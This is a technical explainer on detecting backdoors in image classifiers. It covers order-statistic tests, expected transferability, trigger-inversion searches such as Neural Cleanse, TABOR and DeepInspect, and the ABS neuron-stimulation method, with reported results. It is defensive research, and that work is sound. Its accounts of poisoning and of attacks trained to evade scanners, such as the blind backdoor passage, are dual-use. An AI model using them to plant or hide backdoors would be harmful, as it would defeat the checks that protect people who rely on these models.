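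Some of the values set aside may be clean, and if the fit in step 2 ignored this, the curve's upper tail would be too thin. Xiang and his co-authors therefore fit the curve on the condition that every value used lies below the smallest one set aside.

The exponent corrects for the number of comparisons, which the anomaly index does not do. In a ten-class model, a reciprocal that only one clean pair in 1,000 would exceed gives $p=0.086$, and the defender does not flag the model. If only one clean pair in 10,000 would exceed it, $p=0.009$ and the defender flags the model.

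Some pairs of classes are easy to confuse even without a backdoor, so a small change is enough to make the classifier mistake one for the other. An optional correction uses the misclassification rates recorded during the search to estimate how much this confusion reduces the size of the change, then adds that amount back.

Xiang and his co-authors tested 100 ten-class CIFAR-10 models in four groups of 25. The table shows how many models the basic version of their test flagged and how many Neural Cleanse flagged with the default weight on the mask. For backdoored models, their test counted as correct only if it identified a true source class and the target, while Neural Cleanse had to identify only the target.

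| Group of 25 models | Order-statistic test | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger of four faint pixels, one source class | 23 | 9 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, one source class | 23 | 4 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, nine source classes | 25 | 25 |
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 4 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about the statistics, because Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that works on all classes and these triggers are neither patches nor universal. The third row is a fairer comparison, and both methods found every backdoor there. The order-statistic test had fewer false alarms, but 0 out of 25 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 11%.

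Two later methods change the grouping. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) tests each possible target class $c$ separately. It leaves out the $K-1$ pairs that lead to $c$, fits the curve $G_c$ to all the others, and then combines the results:

$$p_c=1-G_c(r_{c,\max})^{K-1},\qquad p=1-(1-p_{\min})^{K}$$

The second formula corrects for testing $K$ classes. If the smallest $p_c$ is 0.004, the final $p$ is 0.04 with ten classes, which is low enough to flag the model, but 0.16 with 43 classes, which is too high. *L-RED* (2020) uses only one value per class, so it needs far fewer searches. It sets aside the largest value, fits $G$ to the rest and computes $p=1-G(r_{\max})^K$. This again leaves only $K-1$ values for the fit, or just one when there are two classes.

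### Expected transferability for two classes

A test for two-class models has to judge each label without comparing it with others. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) does this by measuring how often a small change that flips one image to the other class also flips other images. In a clean model, the smallest change that flips an image is usually specific to that image, whereas in a backdoored model the trigger is a small change that flips almost every image.

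The formal definition allows for searches that don't find the exact minimum. For an image $x$, consider every change that flips $x$ and whose norm is within $\epsilon$ of the smallest possible. The transferable set $T_\epsilon(x)$ contains the images with the same predicted class as $x$ that at least one of these changes also flips. For two images $X$ and $Y$ drawn at random from class $i$, the expected transferability is

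$$\mathrm{ET}_i=P\big(Y\in T_\epsilon(X)\big)$$

If $\mathrm{ET}_i$ is above 1/2, the defender flags the other class as a target. The value 1/2 comes from counting pairs of images. Let $P_{MT}$ be the probability that the changes transfer in both directions, and $P_{NT}$ the probability that they transfer in neither. Since $X$ and $Y$ are interchangeable, transfer from $X$ to $Y$ is as likely as transfer from $Y$ to $X$, and adding the two probabilities counts mutual transfer twice and one-way transfer once. So $2\,\mathrm{ET}_i=P_{MT}+(1-P_{NT})$, which gives

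$$\mathrm{ET}_i=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(P_{MT}-P_{NT})$$

The statistic is above 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more likely than no transfer.

This identity doesn't imply that clean models fall below 1/2 and backdoored ones above it. Xiang and colleagues prove that $P_{MT}$ goes to 0 as $\epsilon$ goes to 0, which keeps clean models at or below 1/2 in the limit. They also prove that ET equals 1 if the backdoor always works and the trigger's norm is at most $\epsilon$. The first result needs an $\epsilon$ near zero and the second needs one at least as large as the trigger's norm, but in practice $\epsilon$ is the error of whichever search the defender uses. The case for the threshold therefore rests on experiments. In one, they tested 50 pairs of images on each of six clean models. For most pairs, the smallest change that flipped both images was larger than the changes needed to flip each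 one separately.

The defender can estimate ET from only a few clean images, 20 per class in the main experiment. For each image, the defender runs the search repeatedly from random starting points and tries every change it finds on the other 19 images, stopping when four runs in a row flip no new image. Each image contributes the fraction of the other 19 that its changes flip, so 15 flipped images give 0.79. ET is the average over all 20 images.

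Xiang and colleagues built 145 two-class tasks from six image datasets and trained a clean model for each. They also trained 250 backdoored models, many with both classes as targets, which leaves no clean label for comparison. Using a threshold of 1/2 throughout, they detected the backdoor and identified all its targets in 136 of 145 models with faint additive triggers and 103 of 105 with patches. On the 145 clean models, the search for additive triggers raised no false alarms, while the patch search, which uses Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern, raised 14. A defender who doesn't know the trigger type would run both searches and so wrongly flag about 10% of clean models.

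The team also tested whether a cut-off on the mask norm could identify target labels. Within a single dataset, the norms of target and clean labels were mostly separable, but the right cut-off varied between datasets because 96×96-pixel images need larger masks than 32×32 ones. A defender with no clean reference models couldn't know which cut-off to use.

The method extends to more classes if the defender treats all classes except the suspected target as one. Xiang and colleagues tested three clean models and nine models with one, two or three backdoors, across three datasets. The highest ET of any class ranged from 0 to 0.27 in the clean models and from 0.65 to 0.99 in the backdoored ones.

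## Why does the search sometimes find the wrong pattern, and how do later methods correct it?

Every test that compares labels relies on the search to find a small trigger wherever one exists. If the search returns a large pattern for the target label, that label looks like the others and the test misses the backdoor.

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the smallest trigger, because it settles in a local minimum, a point where no small step lowers the loss, and a much better solution may lie elsewhere. Guo and colleagues, who built the TABOR scanner, point out that deep networks have many local minima, so the search returns some solution for every label of every model, backdoored or not. In a backdoored model, the solution may be the planted trigger, a pattern for a label that nobody targeted, or a pattern for the target label that barely overlaps with the planted trigger.

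### A wing instead of a rectangle

The search may find a typical feature of the target class instead of the trigger. For example, a network learns in training that wings are evidence of an airplane, so painting a wing-like shape on a picture of a frog may also produce the label "airplane". If that is the attacker's target label, the search could find either the trigger or the wing-like shape.

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested Neural Cleanse on a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target. They ran the search on the airplane label from different random starting masks and patterns. About 60% of the runs found a pattern close to the rectangle, but about 40% found a shape that resembled a wing. For "deer", which was not a target, the search found something like an antler. Their own scanner avoids this problem by using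 the network's inner neurons to guide the search. They identified the wing and the antler by eye, and the 60/40 split comes from a single model, so other models may behave differently.

Finding the wing can cause the method to miss the backdoor, because the wing may be no smaller than the antler and the patterns for the other labels. The weight on trigger size, $\lambda$, starts at 0, so size doesn't affect which minimum the search enters first. Once the size penalty starts, it mostly trims the pattern already found, because turning a wing into a rectangle would usually require passing through patterns that work less well.

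A defender can repeat the search and keep the smallest result. If each run has a 60% chance of finding the trigger and the runs are independent, three runs find it at least once 94% of the time and five runs 99%. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of runs. Tao and colleagues ran the search three times per pair of classes in one experiment and kept the smallest trigger. Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse five times in their comparisons but averaged the results, so their detection rates reflect a typical single run.

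### Too few clean images

The search also works less well when the defender has fewer clean images. For CIFAR-10 models with triggers covering about 6% of the image, Liu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the backdoored models with all 50,000 training images and 20% with ten images, one per label. They counted a detection as successful if the flagged labels included the true target. Many published models come with only a few sample images, so the ten-image result may be closer to what a buyer would get.

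A small set of images makes the search too easy. Let $s_t(X)$ be the size of the smallest pattern that sends every image in the set $X$ to label $t$. Adding images to the set can only rule patterns out, so

$$X\subset X'\quad\Rightarrow\quad s_t(X)\le s_t(X')$$

With ten images, the search can adjust 4,096 mask and pattern values to change only ten predictions, so it can often find a small pattern that works on those images but on few others. This makes the patterns found for clean labels smaller. The pattern for the target label shrinks less, because the trigger is already small and works on almost any image. The size gap that the outlier test needs therefore narrows.

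The next table gives the detection rates by network for pixel-space triggers only, which here are patches and two faint patterns spread over the whole image. Each row covers 17 backdoored models.

| Dataset | Network | One image per label | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 22% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 27% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 7% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 7% | 73% |
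| GTSRB | Network in Network | 22% | 78% |
| GTSRB | VGG | 22% | 60% |
| GTSRB | ResNet110 | 33% | 67% |

The direction is the same in every row, but the rates are rough. For the CIFAR-10 VGG network, Liu and colleagues report 60% here but 40% in another experiment with triggers of the same size. They were also promoting a rival scanner, although they report trying other settings to improve Neural Cleanse.

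Those attempts helped little with one image per label. On the Network in Network models, adding images through standard data augmentation raised detection from 40% to 60%, but the share of clean models that passed fell from 85% to 40%. On the VGG models, changing $\lambda$ at a different rate raised detection from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean models that passed fell from 100% to 72%. Liu and colleagues suspect that augmented images are too similar to the originals to add real variety.

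Accidental patterns also appear when the defender has dozens of images. Tao and colleagues used 50 ImageNet photographs to search for a pattern that makes a clean model classify sea turtles as kangaroos, requiring a 90% success rate on those photographs. The pattern from Neural Cleanse worked on only 28% of the validation turtles, which the search had not used. Doubling the number of photographs generally improved success on unseen images. A defender can therefore check a recovered trigger by testing it on images held back from the search.

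### TABOR's penalties

TABOR tries to keep the search away from implausible patterns. Guo and colleagues compared planted triggers with the wrong patterns that the search returned and turned the differences into penalties, which they add to the loss:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\ell\big(f(x'),y_t\big)+R_{\text{size}}+R_{\text{scatter}}+R_{\text{block}}$$

$R_{\text{size}}$ grows with the mask's values and also with any colour that the pattern holds outside the mask. The latter has little effect on the image, but without a penalty it can drift freely. $R_{\text{scatter}}$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

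$$s(m)=\sum_{i,j}(m_{ij}-m_{i,j+1})^2+\sum_{i,j}(m_{ij}-m_{i+1,j})^2$$

For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of borders between covered and uncovered pixels, which also appears in TABOR's quality score.

$R_{\text{block}}$ corresponds to the score's obstruction term. It is the loss $\ell(f(x\odot(1-m)),y)$ for the image's true label $y$ after blanking the pixels under the mask $m$, where $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

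These penalties rely on the same assumptions about the attacker as the quality score. They may not exclude the wing, because a wing-like shape near the edge of a picture can be small and unscattered and hide nothing.

Guo, Wang and colleagues describe a milder error, which they call overlaying, in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a later version of the work. The search finds the planted trigger but returns a larger pattern around it. This is enough to flag the model but less useful for repairing it, and the later version trims the excess in a separate pruning step. The team tested this version on 112 networks from five datasets and reports that it beat Neural Cleanse at restoring triggers, detecting backdoors and removing them.

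TABOR's results are much weaker on models from outside its team. Tao and colleagues report accuracies of 55%, 60% and 60% on rounds 2 to 4 of the TrojAI competition, run by the US backdoor-detection programme. Guessing would give about 50% on an even mix of clean and backdoored models. The competition's triggers can appear anywhere in the image, and some work only on certain classes, so they don't fit TABOR's assumption of a universal trigger in the corner.

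### Replacing the mask and the pattern

Tao and colleagues attribute the problem to the formula for the trigger. Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern and optimises both at once, so the best change to one depends on the current value of the other. When they plotted the loss along two random directions around a solution, they saw several separate dips. Another problem is that the search leaves faint values over much of the image. For a clean CIFAR-10 model, with airplane as the source class and dog as the target, the pattern from Neural Cleanse changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the test images. Most of the changes were slight, but the success rate fell quickly once the team had removed all but about 150 of them.

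Their alternative drops the mask. Each colour value of each pixel gets two unbounded variables, $b_p$ for an increase and $b_n$ for a decrease:

$$x'=\operatorname{clip}\Big(x+\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_p+1\big)-\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_n+1\big)\Big)$$

The function clip keeps the result between 0 and 255. If $b_p$ is very negative, the increase is almost 0, and if it is large, the increase is almost 255. The curve of the increase against $b_p$ is flat at both ends, so a pixel can settle at "no change" or "full change" and still leave that state if doing so lowers the loss. $b_n$ works the same way for decreases.

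With two variables, "no change" lies on the flat part of both curves. If a single variable $b$ set the change to $255\tanh b$, the curve would be steepest at zero change, so the optimiser would rarely settle there and nearly every pixel would end up changed.

To keep the trigger small, the search adds a penalty with an adjustable weight $\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\sum_{i,j}\max_c \tfrac12\Big(\tanh\frac{b_p}{\gamma}+1\Big)+\sum_{i,j}\max_c \tfrac12\Big(\tanh\frac{b_n}{\gamma}+1\Big)$$

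Taking the maximum over the colour channels $c$ counts a pixel once, however many of its channels change. The team sets $\gamma$ to 10, which stretches the penalty curve and keeps a useful gradient for pixels near an extreme. At $b_p=3$, where the increase has reached more than 99% of its maximum, the slope of the penalty is about nine times steeper with $\gamma=10$ than with $\gamma=1$. As in Neural Cleanse, the search adjusts the weight on trigger size according to the current success rate.

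The team tested the parts separately on the airplane-to-dog pair, with ten random starts for each variant.

| Variant | Pixels changed | Success on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.7 | 80.1% |
| Without tanh in the penalty | 46.4 | 79.7% |
| Increases only | 84.5 | 72.6% |
| One variable for both directions | 1,024 (all) | 91.0% |

The full method's pixel count had a standard deviation of about 5 across the ten starts, so the result for this pair depended little on the seed.

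The formula adds changes to the image instead of pasting colours over it, which limits the triggers the search can reproduce exactly. A full increase turns any value into 255, so the search can reproduce a white square or a yellow rectangle. It can only approximate a mid-grey square, because the amount to add would depend on the pixel values underneath.

Across all pairs of classes in the clean CIFAR-10 model, the new triggers worked on 78% of test images on average, against 66% for those from Neural Cleanse. After the team cut the Neural Cleanse triggers to the same number of pixels, their success rate fell to 40%. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the new method changed 400 to 800 pixels while Neural Cleanse changed about 26,000, and it succeeded more often (62% against 42%) in less than half the time. The advantage was smaller on photographs of house numbers, where cutting down the Neural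 Cleanse triggers lowered their success rate by less than one percentage point, probably because a few pixels are enough to draw a digit such as 1.

All of those models were clean, so the results show better optimisation but not yet better detection. A stronger search also shrinks the triggers of ordinary labels, and it helps a scanner only if the target label's trigger shrinks more. To test detection, the team put the new search into K-Arm, a scanner that concentrates on the most promising labels, and ran it on 300 TrojAI models. Accuracy stayed at 85% in round 2, rose from 91% to 92% in round 3 and rose from 87% to 89% in round 4. With 100 models per round, that is about three more models classified correctly out of 300, which could easily be chance.

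Tests against an attacker who anticipates the search are more encouraging, though they use only one dataset. The blind backdoor attack trains a model so that Neural Cleanse can't find its trigger. Tao and colleagues trained such a model on handwritten digits, and their search still gave it an anomaly index of 3.04, above the cut-off of 2. When the attack trained against their search instead, the index was 3.37.

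### Connected and varied candidates

Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, keep the mask and the pattern but change the search objective. They run the search several times for each model and add a diversity penalty, which raises the loss of a new candidate that resembles earlier ones. If the first run ends at the wing, the penalty pushes the second elsewhere. This addresses seed dependence more directly than repeating the search from random starts, since those runs may all end at the same minimum.

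Their second penalty favours a mask in one piece. It treats the mask as a landscape in which high values are hills, and imagines it under water that slowly drains away. An island appears when the water falls below a peak, and two islands merge when it falls below the pass between them. For every island except the most lasting one, the penalty is the squared difference between the level at which it appears (its birth, $b$) and the level at which it merges with a higher one (its death, $d$):

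$$L_{\text{topo}}=\sum_{\text{other islands}}(b-d)^2$$

Suppose a mask has one peak of 0.9 and another of 0.7, and the values between them drop to 0.1. As the threshold falls, the second peak appears as a separate island at 0.7 and merges with the first at 0.1, so the penalty is $(0.7-0.1)^2=0.36$. The search can reduce the penalty by lowering the second peak or by raising the values between the peaks until the two patches join. TABOR's scatter penalty compares only neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't measure whether two solid patches are connected.

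Hu and colleagues then pass the recovered candidates to a small trained classifier, which labels the whole model as clean or backdoored. This avoids relying on the size of one label's trigger, but the defender needs models already known to be clean or backdoored to train the classifier. They report better triggers and better detection on synthetic models and on the TrojAI collections. The preference for connected masks again relies on an assumption about the attacker, in this case that the trigger is not made of several separate pieces.

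### Searching without clean images

A buyer may receive a model without any images. For this case, *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues) first recovers substitute images for every class from the model, much as the Trojan Attack does.

DeepInspect then trains one generator, a second neural network, to produce triggers for all labels. The generator $G$ takes random noise $z$ and a label $t$ and returns a change to add to the image. Training adjusts $G$ while the inspected model $f$ stays fixed, and it minimises

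$$L_{\text{trigger}}+\gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}}+\gamma_2\max\big(0,\;\lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1-\text{threshold}\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy towards $t$ after the change is added. The second, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, pushes the model's output on triggered images towards its output on genuine ones. The third penalizes the size of the change only above a threshold that the defender sets. Chen and colleagues choose the weights so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time.

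DeepInspect's final step is an outlier test on trigger sizes that computes the typical spread only from the labels below the median. This suits the uneven distribution of sizes better than the usual test. DeepInspect differs from Neural Cleanse in its generator, the added changes and this one-sided spread, although Guo and colleagues describe its objective and outlier test as exactly those of Neural Cleanse.

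Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored models, with 10 to 2,622 labels, and their clean counterparts. Averaged over ten repetitions, all the backdoored models scored above 2 and all the clean ones scored below 2. The researchers also gave Neural Cleanse the same artificial images and compared the two methods on traffic-sign models with square triggers of various sizes. Neural Cleanse missed the 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixel triggers, while DeepInspect missed none. Neural Cleanse failed at 2×2 even though a four-pixel trigger should be the easiest to separate by size. When genuine clean images were available, the two methods performed about equally well.

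Trigger inversion is harder when it starts from artificial images instead of photographs. Liu and colleagues explain that optimising these images makes the model far more confident in them than in ordinary images, so it is harder for a trigger to change the model's prediction. When they ran their own scanner on artificial images, the triggers recovered from three of 23 backdoored CIFAR-10 models had success rates below 80%.

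### Searching from a single image

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, show that one clean image can be enough if the defender changes the classifier before searching. Their method, SmoothInv, adds random noise to the image many times, removes most of the noise with a separately trained denoising network $D$, and averages the backdoored model's outputs:

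$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f\big(D(x+\varepsilon)\big)\big]$$

The defender then uses gradient descent to change the single image, within a limit on the total change, until the smoothed classifier $g$ gives the target label. This search uses no mask and no penalty on shape.

On the original model, the search would produce an ordinary adversarial example. Adding random noise to copies of the image drowns out such faint patterns, so the search has to find a visible pattern that still works under many random disturbances. In a backdoored model, the easiest visible pattern to find that produces the target label is usually the trigger. The noisy copies thus partly replace the extra images used in Neural Cleanse. Sun and Kolter report success rates close to 100% for triggers recovered from backdoored ImageNet classifiers.

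The method still needs a target label, and a defender who doesn't know the target has to repeat the search for each label. It also needs a denoiser suited to the images. Good denoisers exist for everyday photographs, but a buyer of a specialised medical or industrial classifier may not have a suitable one.

### Searching with only the model's outputs

The methods so far compute gradients through the network, which requires its weights. Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect black-box because it needs only the model's confidence scores. However, DeepInspect uses gradient descent both to recover images and to train its generator, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how to get those gradients from the scores alone.

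Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, do estimate the gradients from queries. Their method, B3D, searches over a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ of masks and patterns in place of one mask and one pattern. If $F$ is the Neural Cleanse objective, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(m,\Delta)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[F(m,\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m,\Delta)\big]$$

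where both averages run over masks and patterns drawn from $\pi_\theta$. The right-hand side contains the values of $F$ but not its gradient. The defender draws some triggers, stamps them on images, reads off the model's scores and shifts the distribution towards the draws that did well. The estimate is noisy, so B3D needs many queries for each label. The local minima of the original objective also remain, although averaging over many triggers smooths out some of the smallest dips.

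Some services return only the predicted label. Guo, Li and Liu (2022) designed *AEVA* for these services, and it doesn't reconstruct a full trigger. For each label, it estimates the change that would make the model assign that label to images, by checking which small random alterations flip the prediction. In a backdoored model, the change towards the target label tends to concentrate in a few extreme pixel values, because the model responds strongly to the trigger's location. AEVA measures this peak for every label and looks for an outlier.

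*DeBackdoor* (2025) also uses only the model's outputs, and it searches within families of triggers that the defender specifies in advance, such as patches or blended patterns. The attack success rate stays at zero until a candidate flips its first image, so it cannot show whether a weak candidate is improving. DeBackdoor therefore optimises a smoothed version, which rises as the model's scores move towards the target label. The paper reports almost perfect detection over a wide range of attacks. The method depends on the defender's prior knowledge, because the search can find only triggers that one of the chosen families can express or approximate.

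## How can stimulating single neurons expose a backdoor?

Neural Cleanse uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it accepts any small pattern that produces the label "airplane", including a wing. Artificial brain stimulation (ABS), published by Liu and colleagues in 2019, starts inside the network instead. It changes the activation of one inner neuron at a time (the number that the neuron passes to the next layer) and records how the class scores change. If some activation of a single neuron pushes images of every class towards the same label, ABS flags the neuron as suspicious and searches for a trigger that produces this activation. The method is named after electrical brain stimulation, in which researchers apply a current to part of a living brain and observe the response.

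### Why a single neuron may carry the backdoor

In a poisoned training set, the trigger is often the only difference between a stamped picture and its original, so the network learns the trigger as a strong feature of the target label. Liu and colleagues expect one or a few inner neurons to represent this feature, and call them compromised neurons. When a compromised neuron's activation falls within a certain range, the model predicts the target label regardless of what else is in the image.

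This also explains why ABS needs so few images. In a clean model, the activations that lead to a label form separate local regions. In a backdoored model, the target label's region also includes a narrow strip that runs across the whole space, because the trigger works on every image. A defender who starts from any image and varies only the compromised neuron has to cross that strip, so one image per label should be enough to find it. This is the shortcut argument behind Neural Cleanse, applied to a layer's activations instead of pixels.

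Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network with two labels, airplane and car, and two neurons, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, in one of its layers. An ordinary image gives $\alpha$ an activation of 20 and $\beta$ an activation of 0. With the trigger, $\alpha$ rises to 70 and the network answers "car". A defender who doesn't know the trigger can discover this by running the ordinary image, holding $\beta$ at 0 and varying $\alpha$. The score for "car" peaks sharply when $\alpha$ is around 70, rising from its original 0.1 to 1.2. Varying $\beta$ produces no such peak.

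### The neuron stimulation function

The resulting curve is the neuron stimulation function. For an image $x$, a neuron $\alpha$ and a label $t$, it gives the logit $Z_t(v)$ that the network would produce if $\alpha$ had the activation $v$ and every other neuron in the same layer kept its activation for $x$. The later layers recompute their values as usual. Each neuron has one curve for every combination of image and label.

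In most image classifiers the curve consists of straight segments. These networks use the function $\text{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron $\gamma$ in the next layer then has the activation

$$f_\gamma(v)=\text{relu}\big(w_{\alpha\gamma}\,v+w_{\beta\gamma}\,v_\beta+b_\gamma\big)$$

where $w_{\alpha\gamma}$ and $w_{\beta\gamma}$ are weights, $b_\gamma$ is a constant that the network learned, and $v_\beta$ is the fixed activation of $\beta$. Only $v$ varies. If $w_{\alpha\gamma}$ is positive, $f_\gamma$ is zero up to a certain point and rises in a straight line after it. Liu and colleagues call this the turn point:

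$$v^*=-\frac{w_{\beta\gamma}\,v_\beta+b_\gamma}{w_{\alpha\gamma}}$$

Two neurons in the next layer are enough to produce the peak in the example. Suppose their activations are $\text{relu}(v-60)$ and $\text{relu}(v-70)$, and the logit for "car" is 0.1 plus 0.11 times the first minus 0.22 times the second. The logit stays at 0.1 until $v$ reaches 60, climbs to 1.2 at 70 and falls back to 0.1 at 80.

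Each further layer adds up curves made of straight segments and applies relu, so the result also consists of straight segments, with more turn points. Convolutional layers, pooling layers and the additions in residual networks (networks with connections that skip layers) preserve this property. A defender could therefore compute the curve exactly by finding every turn point layer by layer. But with $N$ neurons per layer, the first layer can create about $N$ segments, the second can split each of these into about $N$ more, and after $k$ layers there may be about $N^k$. With 100 neurons per layer and three layers, this is a million segments for a single neuron and image. Real networks have far fewer turn points than this worst case, but Liu and colleagues' exact implementation still took hours to scan a complex model such as a ResNet.

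They therefore approximate the curve by sampling. For each chosen value of $v$, ABS runs only the layers after the stimulated neuron and records all the logits. It has to decide how far to sample and how densely:

- **Range.** Sampling starts at the activation that the image produced and moves in both directions. Beyond the last turn point every curve is a straight line. When the slopes of all the labels' curves have stayed constant over several samples at the upper end, ABS takes increasingly large steps to confirm this and then stops. At the lower end it checks a few evenly spaced points down to zero, the lowest value that relu can produce.
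- **Density.** Three neighbouring samples on a straight segment lie on one line. If they don't for any label, there must be a turn point nearby, and ABS takes more samples between them.

A narrow peak could still fall between two samples. To make this less likely, ABS samples the curves of different labels at different points. If the samples for "car" miss the peak, those for "airplane" may show a bend at about the same place, and ABS then takes more samples there for both labels.

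The sampling rule depends on the curve being straight between turn points, which isn't true of every kind of network. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attributes many of ABS's false positives to the lack of ReLU turn points in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through discrete pulses.

### Choosing the suspects

A network has thousands or millions of neurons, and many can raise some label's score for some image. ABS ranks them by two criteria that follow from the attacker's goal. A compromised neuron should raise the target label's score for every image, and raise it much more than any other label's score.

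For neuron $n$ and label $t$, ABS takes each image $x$ that does not belong to $t$ and measures how far the highest point of the curve lies above the image's original logit. It keeps the smallest of these rises:

$$r_t(n)=\min_{x\notin t}\Big(\max_v Z_t(v)-Z_t^{\text{original}}\Big)$$

It then sorts the labels by $r_t(n)$. The neuron's score is the largest rise minus the second-largest.

Suppose a compromised neuron raises "car" by 9, 7 and 8 on images of three other classes and raises "truck" by at most 1. Its rise for "car" is 7, the smallest of the three, so its score is at least 7 minus 1, or 6. A second neuron responds to wheels and raises "car" by 10 and "truck" by 9 on every image, so its score is only 1. A third raises "car" by 12 on a picture of a truck but by 0.5 on a picture of a frog, so its rise for "car" is 0.5. Ranking the neurons by their largest single rise would put the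 third neuron first and the compromised one last.

Liu and colleagues found both kinds of benign neuron. In a Network in Network model trained on CIFAR-10, for example, one benign neuron raised the outputs for two labels by similar amounts, probably because it represented a feature that the two classes share. ABS passes the ten highest-scoring neurons to the next stage.

This ranking can miss the right neuron. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoored model from the first TrojAI round in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th, so a search restricted to the top ten could not recover the trigger.

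### Finding a trigger that activates the neuron

A peak in the curve shows what would happen if one neuron reached a certain activation while the rest of its layer stayed the same. It doesn't show that any image can bring this about. ABS therefore searches for a trigger that does, using a mask and a pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but with a different objective. For each suspect neuron, it minimises

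$$w_1 f_2-w_2 f_1+w_3\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}-w_4\,\text{SSIM}(x,x')$$

The search tries to increase $f_1$, the activation of the suspect neuron on the triggered image $x'$, and to minimize $f_2$, which measures how much the other neurons in the layer change. The third term is the size of the mask $m$. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the triggered image with the original and ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means they are identical. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ are hyperparameters. If the mask exceeds a maximum size that the defender chooses, the search adds a large extra penalty.

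The target label does not appear in this objective, so a wing helps only if it raises the suspect neuron and leaves its neighbours alone. Because the search didn't optimise for the label, the label can be used afterwards as a separate check. For the version of ABS that entered the TrojAI competition, Liu later added a term that raises the target label's logit to improve performance, apparently because raising the neuron was not always enough.

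Benign neurons usually fail at this stage because several neurons in a layer respond to the same parts of the image, so a change that raises one neuron's activation also changes others. Liu and colleagues call this confounding. The peak in a benign neuron's curve may therefore lie at a combination of activations that no image produces. A compromised neuron responds to the trigger whatever the rest of the image contains, so the trigger can raise its activation more or less independently of the other neurons.

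In a backdoored model for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found one benign and one compromised neuron with similar stimulation functions, so both were suspected. Across all inputs, including poisoned ones, the benign neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, which was too low to raise the label's output. The compromised neuron's activation reached 10.4 on a poisoned image.

Liu and colleagues also compared the suspect neurons across their larger models. In the Network in Network models for CIFAR-10, the search raised the activation of compromised neurons by about 102 times and that of the other suspects by at most 7.6 times. The highest logit rose from about 10 to 113 for the compromised neurons and from 9 to 18 for the others. In the VGG models, the gap in activation was much smaller, at 10.7 times compared with 5.8. The comparison is partly circular, because they counted a suspect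 as compromised if its trigger succeeded almost as often as the best one for that model.

ABS uses 30% of the clean images to construct the trigger and the rest to measure its success rate, the share of test images that it sends to the target label. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing a suspect neuron's success rate with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons and flagging the model if the suspect is an outlier. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code instead uses a fixed threshold of 88%. Neither rule compares trigger sizes between labels, so ABS avoids the problem that makes the anomaly index useless for two-class models.

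### Inverting a photo filter

Liu and colleagues also wanted to find triggers that are not patches, so they used two Instagram filters. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, and the Gotham filter makes it black and white with a bluish tint and high contrast. No single mask and pattern can represent these feature-space triggers, but in a backdoored network a filter can still activate the same neuron on every image.

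The stimulation stage therefore needs no changes, since it never looks at the trigger. In the search, ABS replaces the mask and the pattern with a set of weights $T$ that transforms the image:

$$x'=T\cdot\big[\,x,\ \text{maxpool}(x),\ \text{minpool}(x),\ \text{avgpool}(x)\,\big]$$

The three pooling operations give the largest, smallest and average values in a small window around each pixel. Each new pixel value is a weighted combination of the original colours and these local statistics. Such combinations can imitate simple filters. For example, a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values can turn an image black and white, and moving each pixel further from the average of its surroundings increases contrast. The weights $T$ are the same for all images, but the resulting pixel changes differ from image to image.

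Freely chosen filter weights could also destroy the picture, so the search depends on the SSIM term to keep the result similar to the original. In the CIFAR-10 models, the inverted triggers succeeded 98% of the time when this term's weight, $w_4$, was 10 or less, 25% of the time when it was 100, and 10% when it was 1,000. Presumably the higher weights kept the filter from changing the image enough. Making the weight on the neuron's activation or on the mask size 100 times larger or smaller didn't change the average success rate.

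This version covers only transformations that one layer of weights can describe, and Liu and colleagues tested it on only the two filters. They warn that more complex transformations may violate their assumptions and make ABS ineffective. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single layer with a full neural network and looks for a set of neurons instead of one.

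### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

The evaluation was much larger than the one for Neural Cleanse, with 177 backdoored and 144 clean models from six datasets and seven network designs. Liu and colleagues trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves and took the other seven from earlier work, including *BadNets* and the Trojan Attack. They used nine triggers for their own models: five patches, two faint perturbations and the two filters. Most of the patches and perturbations covered about 6% of the image. They poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training images for patches and filters, but always 50% for perturbations, because lower shares gave weak backdoors. ABS used one clean image per label.

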